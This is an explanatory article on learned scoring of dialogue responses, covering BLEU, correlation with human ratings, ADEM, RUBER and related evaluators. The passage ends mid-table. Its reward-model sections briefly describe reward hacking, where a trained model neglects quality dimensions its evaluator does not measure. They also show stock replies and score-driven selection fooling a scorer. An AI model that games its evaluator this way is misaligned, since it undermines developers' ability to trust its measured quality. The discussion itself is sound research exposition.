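# Learned scoring of responses given a context: single-number quality metrics and what they lose

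## What a learned response score is and how it is tested

A learned evaluator is a model trained to take a context and a response and return a single number, the score s(context, response), meant to express how good the response is. The context is the question, prompt, or conversation so far that the response answers. Developers use these scores to compare versions of a chatbot, choose among several drafts of an answer, and reward a language model during training. An evaluator used to select a model's outputs or to train the model is called a reward model.

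The approach took shape in research on open-ended chatbots in the second half of the 2010s. A chatbot with no task to complete has no obvious measure of success. Researchers had people rate its responses, but Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* that human rating costs too much to repeat for every setting of every model. So researchers borrowed metrics from machine translation and summarization, but these worked badly.

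### Many good responses, one reference

The borrowed metrics compare a response with a reference, a human-written answer to the same context. BLEU, the best known, calculates the proportion of the response's word sequences that also occur in the reference, for each length up to a maximum of usually four words. It then combines these proportions and lowers the score if the response is shorter than the reference. This is reasonable for translation because a sentence has fairly few good translations, so a good one will usually share words with the reference.

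Conversation is different because the same question can have sensible replies with little in common. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) give the example of the question "Do you want to watch a movie today?" One friend might answer that the new Avengers film is out, another that an assignment is still unfinished, and a third might ask whether it will rain tonight. As worded in the paper, no two of these replies share a word, so whichever one is the reference, the other two get a BLEU score of 0.

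BLEU also ignores the context. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, a suggestion to do something active is a fine answer to an invitation to the cinema, but it makes no sense as an answer to a question about whether the other person has heard of any good films. Its BLEU score is the same in both contexts because the response and the reference are the same.

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared automatic metrics with human ratings. Twenty-five volunteers rated responses from 1 to 5, with five responses to each of 20 contexts, first for casual Twitter conversations and then for technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, the best word-overlap metric, a version of BLEU that stops at word pairs, had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated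 significantly with the ratings. Inconsistent ratings don't explain these results, because when Liu and colleagues split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. A hundred responses per domain is a small sample, but on a larger sample of 4,104 Twitter responses, Lowe and colleagues found an even lower correlation of 0.025 for the four-word version of BLEU.

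More references would help in principle, but nobody can write out all the good answers to an open question. The alternative is to drop the reference. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, write a general metric as f(c, r, g), where c is the context, r is the response and g is the human-written reference. A reference-free metric needs only c and r. Working out a response's quality from the context is harder than comparing it with a known good answer. Liu and colleagues raised the possibility that learning to evaluate responses is no easier than learning to produce them.

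### From text to a number

Most learned evaluators have the same two parts. The encoder, by far the larger, turns the text into a vector h, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The score head, often a single small layer, turns that vector into the score. In the simplest case

s = w · h + b

where w holds one learned weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. In 2017 the encoder was a recurrent network, which processes text word by word. By 2021 many dialogue evaluators used BERT, a language model that its developers had already trained on a large body of text, and current reward models usually start from a language model with billions of parameters.

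A general-purpose language model without a score head can also score responses if asked for a grade, and is then called an LLM judge. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tried four ways of asking. They asked for (1) a number from 0 to 100, (2) a verbal grade from "very bad" to "very good", (3) a yes-or-no answer on whether the response was good, with the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score, and (4) a comparison with a fixed model's response. The way of asking affected the results nearly as much as the choice of model.

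The number has to acquire its meaning from somewhere, and there are three common sources:

- Human ratings: a person gives one response a number, for instance from 1 to 5, and training moves the score toward it.
- Real responses set against random ones: training pushes the score of the response that really followed a context above the score of one taken from another conversation, which requires no human judgments of quality.
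- Pairwise comparisons: a person picks the better of two responses to the same context, and training fits the scores to those choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference.

### Agreement with people

To test an evaluator, researchers collect human ratings of a set of responses, compute scores for the same responses, and measure how well the two lists agree. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With x for the ratings, y for the scores and bars for averages, it is

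r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to ranks, so only the order counts. If four responses have ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and scores of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.82. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Rank measures heavily penalize an evaluator that swaps two systems of almost equal quality. For that reason, according to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), the annual competition for machine-translation metrics moved to Pearson correlation for whole systems in 2014.

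It matters a great deal what goes into the lists. Response-level agreement compares the score of each response with the rating of that response. System-level agreement first averages all the scores of each chatbot, and all its ratings, and then compares the averages. The two can come apart almost completely. Take three systems with four responses each:

| System | Human ratings | Scores | Mean rating | Mean score |
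|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 5, 5, 2, 2 | 5, 2, 5, 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.08 over the twelve responses but exactly 1 over the three system averages. Within each system, the score does not help predict which responses people liked. The errors cancel exactly in the averages because the numbers in this example were chosen that way, but ordinary random errors also nearly cancel when there are enough responses. If the error on one response is typically a whole point, the error on an average of 400 independent responses is typically a twentieth of a point.

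Real evaluators show the same pattern. Yeh and colleagues tested RUBER, an early evaluator that learns partly from random responses, on 240 responses from conversations in which speakers play an assigned persona. Its Pearson correlation was 0.13 at the response level and 0.997 at the system level. The system-level figure is based on only four systems, which is very few for a correlation. Two of their other datasets contain only two systems, and there every evaluator gets either +1 or −1 because a straight line always passes through two points, so those correlations are of little use.

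A more serious limit of averaging is that it removes noise but not bias. Adding 0.75 to every score of system A in the table puts A ahead of B, however many responses are averaged. An evaluator that makes few mistakes can therefore still rank systems badly if its mistakes all favor the same system. When Gera and colleagues compared 48 judges and reward models on 63 systems, those that judged individual responses better did not always rank the systems better. The best ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the ranking from human votes.

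Newer models still agree only weakly with people on individual cases. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, choose between two responses in 4,000 cases where a user of the public site Chatbot Arena had already voted. They measured case-by-case agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.22. Yet when the models' choices were used to rank nine systems, two of the five models each got only two of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna got fifteen wrong. Where the two better models agreed with people about which system was better, their verdicts were less noisy than single human votes. For 22 of 23 such comparisons, 25 verdicts were enough to settle the result, while eight of the 23 took 50 or more human votes. With Luna, 16 of the 23 remained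 unsettled at the largest samples tried.

That kappa is probably low partly because each case had only one user's vote, and users differ. A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing the test set, and other sets give much higher figures. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of the untied labels on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, with a kappa of 0.51. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the figures were 96% and 0.90.

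Good system-level results also tend to come from comparisons between systems of very different quality. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that the gains in metric scores that researchers commonly report may not predict how people would judge the systems, and calls for better metrics where differences are small. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with LLM judges that compare every system with one fixed model. These judges rank systems well only within a certain range of ability, even when the overall correlation is high.

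The choice of correlation measure can change which metric ranks highest. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 32 metrics with twelve measures, each combining a way of grouping scores with a correlation coefficient. On the summarization data they examined first, no two measures ranked the metrics in exactly the same order. Across all their datasets, system-level correlation was the worst at distinguishing between metrics.

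System-level agreement is enough for a leaderboard, provided the systems are not too close together. A reward model needs agreement on individual responses, which is a harder standard, because training and selection act on each response before errors can average out.

### What the number leaves out

Suppose two responses to the same question both score 3.2, but one is correct and dull while the other is lively and wrong about a date. A person or program that has only the scores must treat them alike. A score loses whatever distinguishes responses with equal scores, and no later calculation on the scores can recover it. With the simple score head above, changing h in any direction perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. If h has 4,000 entries, there are 3,999 independent directions of this kind. So information about the wrong date may well be present in h and lost only when the head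 computes the score.

*STRIDE* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, states that a reward can carry no more information about the right reasoning than the reward's own entropy, which is at most one bit for a pass-or-fail mark. By the same rule, a five-point rating carries at most about 2.3 bits. A score that measures quality must also be many-to-one, because it has to give different responses of equal quality the same value. *STRIDE* argues that scores must be many-to-one because text has so many more dimensions than the number line. That reason is not sufficient, since a number with unlimited digits could give every possible text its own value, although it would then be a code for the text and not a measure of its quality.

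A score that leaves out detail can still be useful, for example to someone who only needs to know which of two drafts is better. The loss matters when a later step, such as training, depends on the missing information. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat quality as having N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only K. They show that a trained model with a fixed budget of effort and diminishing returns on each dimension will put too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover.

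Information can be lost at three points between a person's opinion and the reported score. The first is labelling, when some of it is never recorded. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that when raters split evenly between two responses, the responses may be equally good or the raters may have barely paid attention. The labels look the same in both cases, so a better training method will not recover the difference from them.

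Training can also discard information that the labels contain. If one person rates a response 1 and another rates it 5, an evaluator trained to minimize squared error does best to predict 3, because (s − 1)² + (s − 5)² is smallest at s = 3. The best prediction for a response that both people rated 3 is also 3, so the predicted score doesn't show whether the raters disagreed.

The last point where information can be lost is at output, when the reported score omits something the evaluator computed. HolisticEval, a dialogue evaluator from 2020, computes separate scores for coherence, fluency and self-consistency. Yeh and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.67 between its coherence score and human ratings of coherence on one dataset. The average of the three scores had a correlation of −0.15 with overall ratings on a different dataset. The change of dataset probably accounts for part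 of that drop, and overall quality is a different target from coherence. Still, loss at output is the easiest kind to repair because the separate scores already exist and only need to be reported, whereas repairing loss at labelling requires going back to the raters.

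## ADEM: predicting a human rating from 1 to 5

The most direct way to build a learned evaluator is to collect human ratings and train a network to predict them. Lowe and colleagues built ADEM in 2017 to do this for Twitter conversations. The full version also reads a human-written reference response. C-ADEM has the same design without the reference, so comparing the two shows how much the reference helps.

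### The ratings and the formula

Lowe and colleagues gathered 4,104 responses to 1,026 contexts from four sources. Two were retrieval systems, which answer with an existing tweet. TF-IDF finds one by matching words, and the Dual Encoder finds one by matching learned vectors. The third, HRED, is a recurrent network that writes a response word by word. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, also wrote new replies.

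Workers on the same site then rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5, with one rating per response. Each worker saw four responses to each of 50 contexts, and all workers saw five common contexts so that their agreement could be measured. Lowe and colleagues removed workers whose agreement with the others had a kappa below 0.2. The median kappa for the remaining workers was 0.63, which is respectable, though they were selected partly for agreeing. Early surveys also asked about other qualities, but the answers were either redundant or unreliable, so Lowe and colleagues kept only the overall rating.

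Four thousand examples are far too few to learn a language from. ADEM therefore takes its encoder from VHRED, a chatbot that had already learned to produce the next message in a conversation. The encoder is hierarchical: one recurrent network reads each message word by word and turns it into a vector, and a second network reads those vectors in order and produces one vector for the whole conversation. ADEM uses it to get a vector c for the context, r for the reference and r̂ for the response under evaluation. The score is

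score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

M and N are square matrices that ADEM learns from the ratings. The first term measures how well the response fits the context, and the second how well it matches the reference. The constants α and β only put the initial scores in the range from 1 to 5. C-ADEM drops the second term:

score = (cᵀM r̂ − α) / β

Training minimizes the sum of (score − human rating)² over the training responses, plus a penalty on large entries in the matrices. M and N start as identity matrices, which makes each term a plain dot product, large when two vectors point the same way. At that stage, the correlation between the scores and the ratings is about zero. Resemblance to the context or the reference is therefore not a usable measure of quality by itself, and all of ADEM's agreement with human ratings comes from training the matrices.

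### How well it agreed with people

On the test set of 616 responses, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings. C-ADEM, which doesn't need a human-written reference, had a correlation of 0.363. Squaring these shows that a straight-line prediction accounts for 19% of the variation in ratings with ADEM and 13% with C-ADEM. Both correlations are low, but they are far above those of the word-overlap metrics, and C-ADEM keeps most of ADEM's agreement with the human ratings.

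ADEM helped with the problem that motivated it, which was that word-overlap metrics give low scores to many good responses. People gave 237 of the test responses a 4 or a 5. After Lowe and colleagues rescaled every metric to match the average and spread of the human ratings, BLEU and ROUGE, two word-overlap metrics, both scored 146 of these responses below 2. ADEM scored 60 of the 146 above 4. It also made bad mistakes. In one conversation, somebody asks whether it is getting light outside and the other person says it's time to sleep. The human rater gave the response "i'm going to the beach" a 1, while ADEM gave it a rescaled score of 5.

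The paper's most impressive figure is a system-level correlation of 0.954, calculated from only four systems, one of which is the human writers. With four points, a correlation must reach 0.950 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this one only just passes. All four systems had also supplied training data, which made the test easier than evaluating a new chatbot would be.

For that situation, Lowe and colleagues ran a leave-one-out experiment. They trained ADEM on three of the four sources and tested it on responses from the fourth:

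| Source left out of training | Pearson correlation on that source | Pearson correlation on the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.196 | 0.409 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.027 | 0.373 |
| HRED | 0.148 | 0.396 |
| Human writers | 0.148 | 0.298 |
| Average | 0.130 | 0.37 |

The ADEM paper concludes that the model generalizes to every source except the Dual Encoder. That conclusion is generous, since a correlation of 0.148 accounts for about 2% of the variation in human ratings. The smaller training set doesn't explain the low correlation, because removing a random quarter of the data left the correlation on the whole test set at 0.384.

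The two columns are not quite comparable, however. Human replies are better on average than retrieved ones, so an evaluator can get a fair correlation on the mixed test set just by recognizing where a response came from. That advantage disappears when all the responses come from one source. The paper doesn't report a fully trained ADEM's correlation on each source separately, so the drop to 0.130 could mean that ADEM transfers badly to new systems, or that it was never good at ranking responses from the same system. In either case, it is a poor tool for choosing among several drafts from a new chatbot.

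### Why squared error pulls scores toward the average

Lowe and colleagues noticed that ADEM's scores were too conservative. In their published examples, ADEM gave scores of 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4 to three responses that people rated 5. They suspected that the squared-error objective was the cause, and a short calculation supports this explanation.

Suppose an evaluator extracts some signal z from the text, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The signal has a correlation of r with the human ratings, whose average is ȳ and whose standard deviation is s. The evaluator predicts ȳ + kz, where k sets how widely the predictions spread. The average squared error is then

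s² − 2krs + k²

and it is smallest at k = rs. The best linear prediction therefore has a spread equal to the correlation times the spread of the human ratings. A perfect evaluator would use the whole range, and one whose signal is worthless should give every response the average.

Now put in some numbers. The human ratings in ADEM's test set average about 2.7. Assume for illustration a standard deviation of 1.3, and take ADEM's correlation of 0.436:

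| Strategy | Spread of predictions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 2.7 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Best linear prediction | 0.57 | 1.37 |
| Match the spread of the human ratings | 1.30 | 1.91 |

When the correlation is below 0.5, spreading the scores as widely as people do produces a larger squared error than giving every response the average score. With the best spread, a standard deviation of 0.57, a score of 5 is four standard deviations above average and almost never occurs. If the relation is roughly linear, responses that people rate 5 will have an average score of 2.7 + 0.436² × 2.3, or about 3.1, and responses rated 1 will average about 2.4, a difference of less than one point.

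Shrinking the scores by a constant factor keeps the responses in the same order, and multiplying by 1.3/0.57 restores the original spread. But a score near 2.7 can mean two different things. The response may be clearly mediocre, or it may be full of slang that the encoder can't represent, so the model predicts the average. The same score minimizes expected squared error in both cases, and rescaling can't separate them.

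Correlations don't reveal compression, because they don't depend on the spread or general level of the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models that grade essays, shows how large an error in level can go unnoticed. On one collection of essays, pairs of trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while the language models differed from each other by 15 to 33%.

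Compression also appears in essay grading. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight language models score 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6 with no training on human scores. The spread of the median model's scores was 0.62 times the human spread. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people rated 6 and 2.15 to essays that people rated 1. These models weren't trained to minimize squared error on the essay scores, so ADEM's objective can't be the only cause of compression.

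Some of that gap comes from how the comparison works. A person who gives an essay a 6 may have been a little generous, and a second person would probably give it less. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore sorts essays by one rater's score and compares the model with a second rater. Agreement between people on the essays in Rangel and Davalos's dataset is about 0.75. If we treat that as a correlation, a second rater would give the essays rated 6 an average of roughly 5.2. This noise would then explain less than half of the distance between 6 and 4.

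A simple remedy is to rescale the scores after training. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026) fits a linear correction on essays held out from training. The compression it corrects is slight. On a scale from 0 to 1, essays with a true score of 1 receive between 0.95 and 0.99 from the trained scorer. The formula predicts such slight compression for an accurate evaluator. For an evaluator as weak as ADEM, stretching the scores to match the spread of human ratings would raise the squared error from 1.37 to 1.91.

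Rangel and Davalos also tried learning new boundaries between the grades from 100 essays with human scores. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The best open-weight model's kappa fell from 0.604 to 0.538 after this correction, because whole-number scores leave few boundaries to move. Averaging three models before drawing the boundaries gave 0.621. Adding essay length gave 0.758, about as high as agreement between people, and length alone gave 0.688. Most of the gain therefore came from length, which was new information. This suggests a smaller role for calibration than Rangel and Davalos give it, since they conclude that poor calibration is what limits these scorers. Stronger models may need less help, since Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 with no correction, though on only 50 essays.

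### Jumbled words, same average

Sai and colleagues examined ADEM's scores in 2019 and found them crowded into a narrow band. On real Twitter replies the scores averaged 2.75 with a standard deviation of 0.34. Sai and colleagues then altered the replies in various ways and scored them again:

| Change to the reply | Average score | Correlation with the original scores | Altered reply scored higher |
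|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | | |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 0.55 | 64% |
| Some words repeated at random | 2.70 | 0.91 | 38% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 0.68 | 47% |
| Word order reversed | 2.75 | 0.52 | 49% |
| Everything but nouns removed | 2.73 | 0.29 | 51% |
| Replaced by "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 0.34 | 87% |

Jumbling or reversing the words of a reply leaves ADEM's average score unchanged, but the correlations of 0.68 and 0.52 mean that many individual scores moved, about as often up as down. Word order therefore affects the score, but in a way that has little to do with quality. Removing the punctuation disturbed the scores more than repeating words at random did, although human raters hardly minded its absence and gave a sample of those replies an average of 4.83. One stock phrase scored higher than the real reply in 87% of conversations.

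Sai and colleagues trace the narrow band to the formula. For a fixed context and reference, everything in it except r̂ is constant, so it reduces to

score = a · r̂ − b, where a = (Mᵀc + Nᵀr)/β and b = α/β

ADEM's score is linear in the response vector. If two responses have vectors r̂₁ and r̂₂ and scores s₁ and s₂, a response whose vector lies a fraction t of the way from the first to the second must score s₁ + t(s₂ − s₁). So if two good replies both score 4.5, any reply whose vector lies between theirs also scores 4.5, even if it is nonsense. This is a real restriction because conversation has many good replies with little in common. The harm depends on how often the encoder places bad replies between good ones, which Sai and colleagues did not measure.

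They also argue that a formula of this type forces the response vectors to bunch together, so that the spread of the scores can't be widened. As evidence, they report that the vectors of 200,000 responses had an average cosine similarity of 0.59 with their mean, where 1 would mean that they all point in the same direction. The vectors may be bunched, but that doesn't limit the spread, because tripling every entry of M and N triples all the differences between scores without changing any vector. A linear formula can produce any spread, but the training objective discourages a wide one, as does the penalty on large matrix entries.

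The test data also weakens the complaint about the narrow spread. The replies came from a corpus of 4,232 short Twitter exchanges that Microsoft (2015) released. Every reply had an average rating of 4 or higher from crowdsourced raters. Even a perfect evaluator would give such replies similar scores, so a standard deviation of 0.34 is partly to be expected.

The average of 2.75 is harder to explain. A perfect evaluator would average above 4, and even one with ADEM's correlation and the compression worked out above would score replies rated 4.5 at about 3.0. ADEM may still have separated good replies from bad ones to some extent, because its scores on the mixed test set of 2017 averaged only about 2.0, compared with 2.7 for people. But when Sai and colleagues used ADEM to score the output of a chatbot they had deliberately left almost untrained, the average was 2.64, barely below the 2.75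 for real replies. They assumed that this output deserved a 1 and did not have people rate it.

The results for altered replies don't depend on the corpus, since they compare each reply with a damaged copy of itself. Starting from good replies makes that test stricter, because jumbling a good reply should lower its score by several points.

In a last experiment, Sai and colleagues selected responses by their ADEM score. They followed the formula's gradient to find a response vector that scored between 4.6 and 4.9, then searched 470,000 real tweets for the ones with the nearest vectors. The best of these had an average score of 3.62. Scoring every tweet and taking the highest raised the average to 3.93. Human annotators gave 250 of the top-scoring responses an average rating of 1.9. Selecting by ADEM thus raised the score by about a point but replaced replies that people liked with replies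 that made no sense in the conversation. The same can happen when a reward model is used to pick the best of many drafts, because the responses it overrates most are the most likely to be picked.

### Lowe's retrospective

In 2019 Ryan Lowe, the paper's first author, described its flaws on ML Retrospectives, a site where researchers reassess their own papers. Lowe now considered ADEM's ability to generalize "quite poor" and knew of nobody who had used it to evaluate a dialogue system, even though the paper had won a best paper award.

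Part of the reason was an email from a student who had sorted 84 responses into seven groups and scored them with ADEM. The real replies averaged 3.1, and the student's groups of general replies and of trash both averaged 2.9. The other four groups differed in relevance and length:

| Average ADEM score | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the context | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Irrelevant to the context | 3.5 | 2.7 |

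Short irrelevant replies scored as high as short relevant ones, and higher than the real replies. Among long replies, relevance made a difference of 0.4 points. The groups are small, with 84 responses in all, but a usable evaluator should pass a test this simple.

Lowe traces the preference for short replies to how the team collected its data. The Mechanical Turk workers who wrote the human replies earned little and had no reason to write more than the minimum, so their replies, which were rated higher than those from any other source, tended to be short. Early versions of ADEM did well just by giving short responses high scores. The team added extra copies of longer responses to the training data, but Lowe thinks this did not fully solve the problem.

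Lowe also blames the size of the dataset. In the 2017 results, training on half of the data gave a correlation of 0.391 and training on all of it gave 0.395, which suggests that more data of the same kind would have helped little. Replies from more systems, and from writers with a reason to write at length, would probably have helped more.

Lowe discloses that, before publication, the team tried ADEM on the Twitter and Ubuntu ratings from its own 2016 study of word-overlap metrics. The scores had no correlation with the human ratings on either. The team expected this for Ubuntu's technical chats, but not for Twitter, the domain of ADEM's training data. It attributed the failure to different collection methods and different raters, who were computer science students instead of Mechanical Turk workers. Lowe writes that the result should have been a red flag and that the paper should have reported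 it. If changing the raters and procedure within the same domain can remove all correlation, then ADEM had learned patterns specific to one dataset more than what makes a reply good in general.

ADEM's scores were more compressed than the published examples suggested. Lowe recalls choosing examples to avoid scores between 2 and 3, which were the most common, and the paper did not mention this selection.

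Lowe also asks whether a rating from 1 to 5 is the right thing to collect, since people vary a great deal in how they use the scale. ADEM had one rating for each response, so a 3 from a harsh rater counted the same in the squared error as a 3 from a generous one.

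## RUBER: learning from real and random replies instead of ratings

ADEM learned from 4,104 human ratings, which tied it to the people and conversations that Lowe's team had. In *RUBER*, Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) trained an evaluator without any ratings. They used the actual reply to each message in a conversation archive as an example of a good response, and a reply taken from another conversation as an example of a bad one, a method called negative sampling. Archived conversations are easy to collect, so they could train on 1,449,218 message-reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese forum, about 350 times as many examples as ADEM had ratings.

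### From two messages to a score

RUBER blends a reference-free score with a reference-based one. The reference-free part uses only the reply and the last message of the context. Each word in these texts becomes a vector, and a recurrent network processes the words once forward and once backward. The final states of the two passes, joined end to end, represent the message or reply as a whole. One such encoder produces the vector q for the message, and another produces r for the reply.

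The network then computes what Tao and colleagues call a quadratic feature:

qᵀMr = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ Mᵢⱼ rⱼ

Each entry Mᵢⱼ of the learned matrix M weights the combination of feature i of the message with feature j of the reply. If q₁ is large for questions about the time and r₇ is large for replies that name an hour, a positive M₁₇ raises the total when such a reply follows such a question.

ADEM's context term has the same form, but ADEM only rescales the result, so its score is linear in the response vector. RUBER passes q, r and qᵀMr through a nonlinear layer, so nonsense whose vector lies between those of two good replies can score lower than both. The last step is a sigmoid, s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which turns any number a into a score between 0 and 1.

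Training compares the real reply r with a random reply r⁻ to the same message and minimizes

J = max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻))

The loss J is zero once the real reply leads by at least the margin Δ, which was 0.05 in the final version. Suppose the real reply scores 0.62 and the random one 0.60. The lead of 0.02 is 0.03 short of the margin, so J = 0.03. Training has to raise the real reply's score and lower the random one's. The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), or 0.236 at the first score and 0.240 at the second. If we move each sigmoid's input a by 0.1 times its slope, the scores become 0.6255 and 0.5942, and the loss falls to 0.0187. After two more steps the lead passes 0.05, and the pair stops affecting training. A real training step changes M and the other weights, which all the pairs share, instead of changing a directly.

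The loss J depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give the same loss as 0.3 and 0.2. Training therefore does not ensure that a 0.7 means the same thing for replies to different messages, but the usual correlation with human ratings compares scores across messages.

### How well it agreed with people

RUBER's reference-based part takes the largest and smallest values in each dimension of the reply's word vectors, does the same for a human-written reference, and computes the cosine similarity of the two results. Tao and colleagues tested RUBER on two chatbots, one that retrieves existing replies and one that writes new ones. Nine volunteers rated 300 samples as 0 (bad), 1 (borderline) or 2 (good).

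| Pearson correlation | Retrieval chatbot | Generating chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU on word pairs | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Reference-based part | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Reference-free part | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Average of both parts | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Two human raters, averaged over all pairs | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The reference-free part did better than the reference-based part on both chatbots, which is impressive for a scorer trained without ratings. Tao and colleagues also say the blended score has near-human correlation, but the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. It compares single raters with each other, while the other rows compare a metric with the average of nine raters, which is much less noisy. If the raters' scores vary about equally, the reference-free part would correlate with a single rater at only about 0.32 and 0.30 on the two chatbots, while a single rater would correlate with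 the average of the other eight at about 0.66 and 0.64.

Tao, Mou and colleagues (2018) added a second test to the final version of *RUBER*, applying the trained scorer unchanged to 150 pairs from another Chinese forum, Baidu Tieba. The reference-free part's correlation with ratings fell from 0.41 to 0.29, so it accounted for half as much of their variation. They call the loss slight, which is a fairer description of the blended score, whose best version still reached 0.39.

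The reference-based part did not always help. *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) introduced BERT-RUBER, which replaces RUBER's fixed word vectors with BERT vectors that depend on the surrounding words. On 300 English replies from one chatbot, RUBER's reference-free part correlated with human ratings at 0.28, and the best BERT version at 0.55. Adding the reference-based part to the best BERT version lowered its correlation to 0.49.

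Ghazarian and colleagues tried twelve versions on the same 300 replies, and 0.55 was the best result, so it is probably somewhat too high. A later test on replies from five chatbots, described below, found a correlation of 0.02 for BERT-RUBER. Picking the best of twelve can hardly explain a difference that large, which suggests that the score transfers poorly to other chatbots.

### What the score measures

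Every reply in the archive is the real reply to one message and can be drawn as the random reply to any other. Over training, the good and bad examples therefore contain the same replies. Polite, dull, witty and false replies appear equally often in both, so only the match between reply and message helps to separate the good examples from the bad.

For BERT-RUBER we can work out exactly what the ideal score is. Its best version drops the margin loss and learns to label real pairs 1 and random pairs 0. With one random reply for every real one and unlimited data, the best possible score is

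s = P(r | q) / (P(r | q) + P(r))

where P(r | q) is how often the reply follows this message and P(r) is how often it occurs in the archive as a whole. A stock reply such as "I don't know" follows many messages about equally often, so its score is near 0.5. Replies specific to the message score higher, which is desirable in a chatbot.

But suppose that one message in 10,000 asks when the Titanic sank. Sixty percent of the replies are the correct "It sank in 1912" and 2% are the incorrect "It sank in 1915," and neither sentence occurs anywhere else. Each reply is 10,000 times as common after this question as in the whole archive, so both get a score of 0.9999. The score doesn't depend on how many people make the mistake, because that changes P(r | q) and P(r) by the same factor.

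A real network only approximates this formula, and the margin loss doesn't give such a simple one. But both methods train on the same two kinds of pair, and neither kind shows whether a reply is true. A fluent, on-topic but false reply therefore passes. Information about truth is lost at labelling, because nobody recorded which replies were true.

The same reasoning predicts that changing the bad examples should change what the score measures. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, tested this with MaUdE, an evaluator that uses a compact version of BERT to read each message and a recurrent network to follow the conversation. Ryan Lowe, ADEM's first author, was part of the team. They trained MaUdE on bad examples of two kinds, first separately and then together. Replies from elsewhere included real, machine-written and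 paraphrased replies to other contexts. Damaged replies were real replies with words shuffled, dropped or repeated. The average scores were:

| Reply being scored | Trained on replies from elsewhere | Trained on damaged replies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reply | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Reply from another conversation | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Real reply, words shuffled | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
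| Real reply, some words repeated | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

After training on damaged replies alone, MaUdE scored a reply from an unrelated conversation at 0.97, almost the same as the real one. Training on replies from other conversations had the opposite effect. Trained this way, RUBER's network even scored shuffled replies slightly higher on average than intact ones, 0.47 against 0.44.

Training on both kinds let MaUdE detect both faults, but the score gap between real replies and replies from other conversations shrank from 0.40 to 0.29. A low score also became harder to interpret, since it could now mean that the reply was off-topic or that its words were in the wrong order.

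MaUdE also agreed with people more on some qualities than on others. Sinha and colleagues compared its average score for a conversation with existing human ratings of eight qualities. The Spearman correlation was 0.73 for inquisitiveness, 0.21 for making sense and −0.04 for avoiding repetition. The mean over all eight was 0.24, compared with 0.20 for RUBER.

### Replies that share words with the context

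Random replies are usually easy to reject because they are off-topic. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a harder test, DailyDialog++, with five good replies for each of 19,071 contexts from everyday English conversations. For 11,429 of the contexts, annotators also wrote five bad replies that use words from the context or related words. For example, after a speaker says that doing push-ups is a piece of cake, one bad reply offers the other person a piece of cake before the gym.

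Sai and colleagues also built an evaluator, DEB, to find out whether much more training data would solve the problem. DEB starts from BERT, trains further on a collection of 727 million context-reply pairs from Reddit along with as many random replies, and finishes on the good and random replies of DailyDialog++. Each test then mixed equal numbers of good and bad replies, so guessing would be right half the time:

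| Evaluator | Accuracy with random bad replies | Accuracy with word-sharing bad replies |
|---|---|---|
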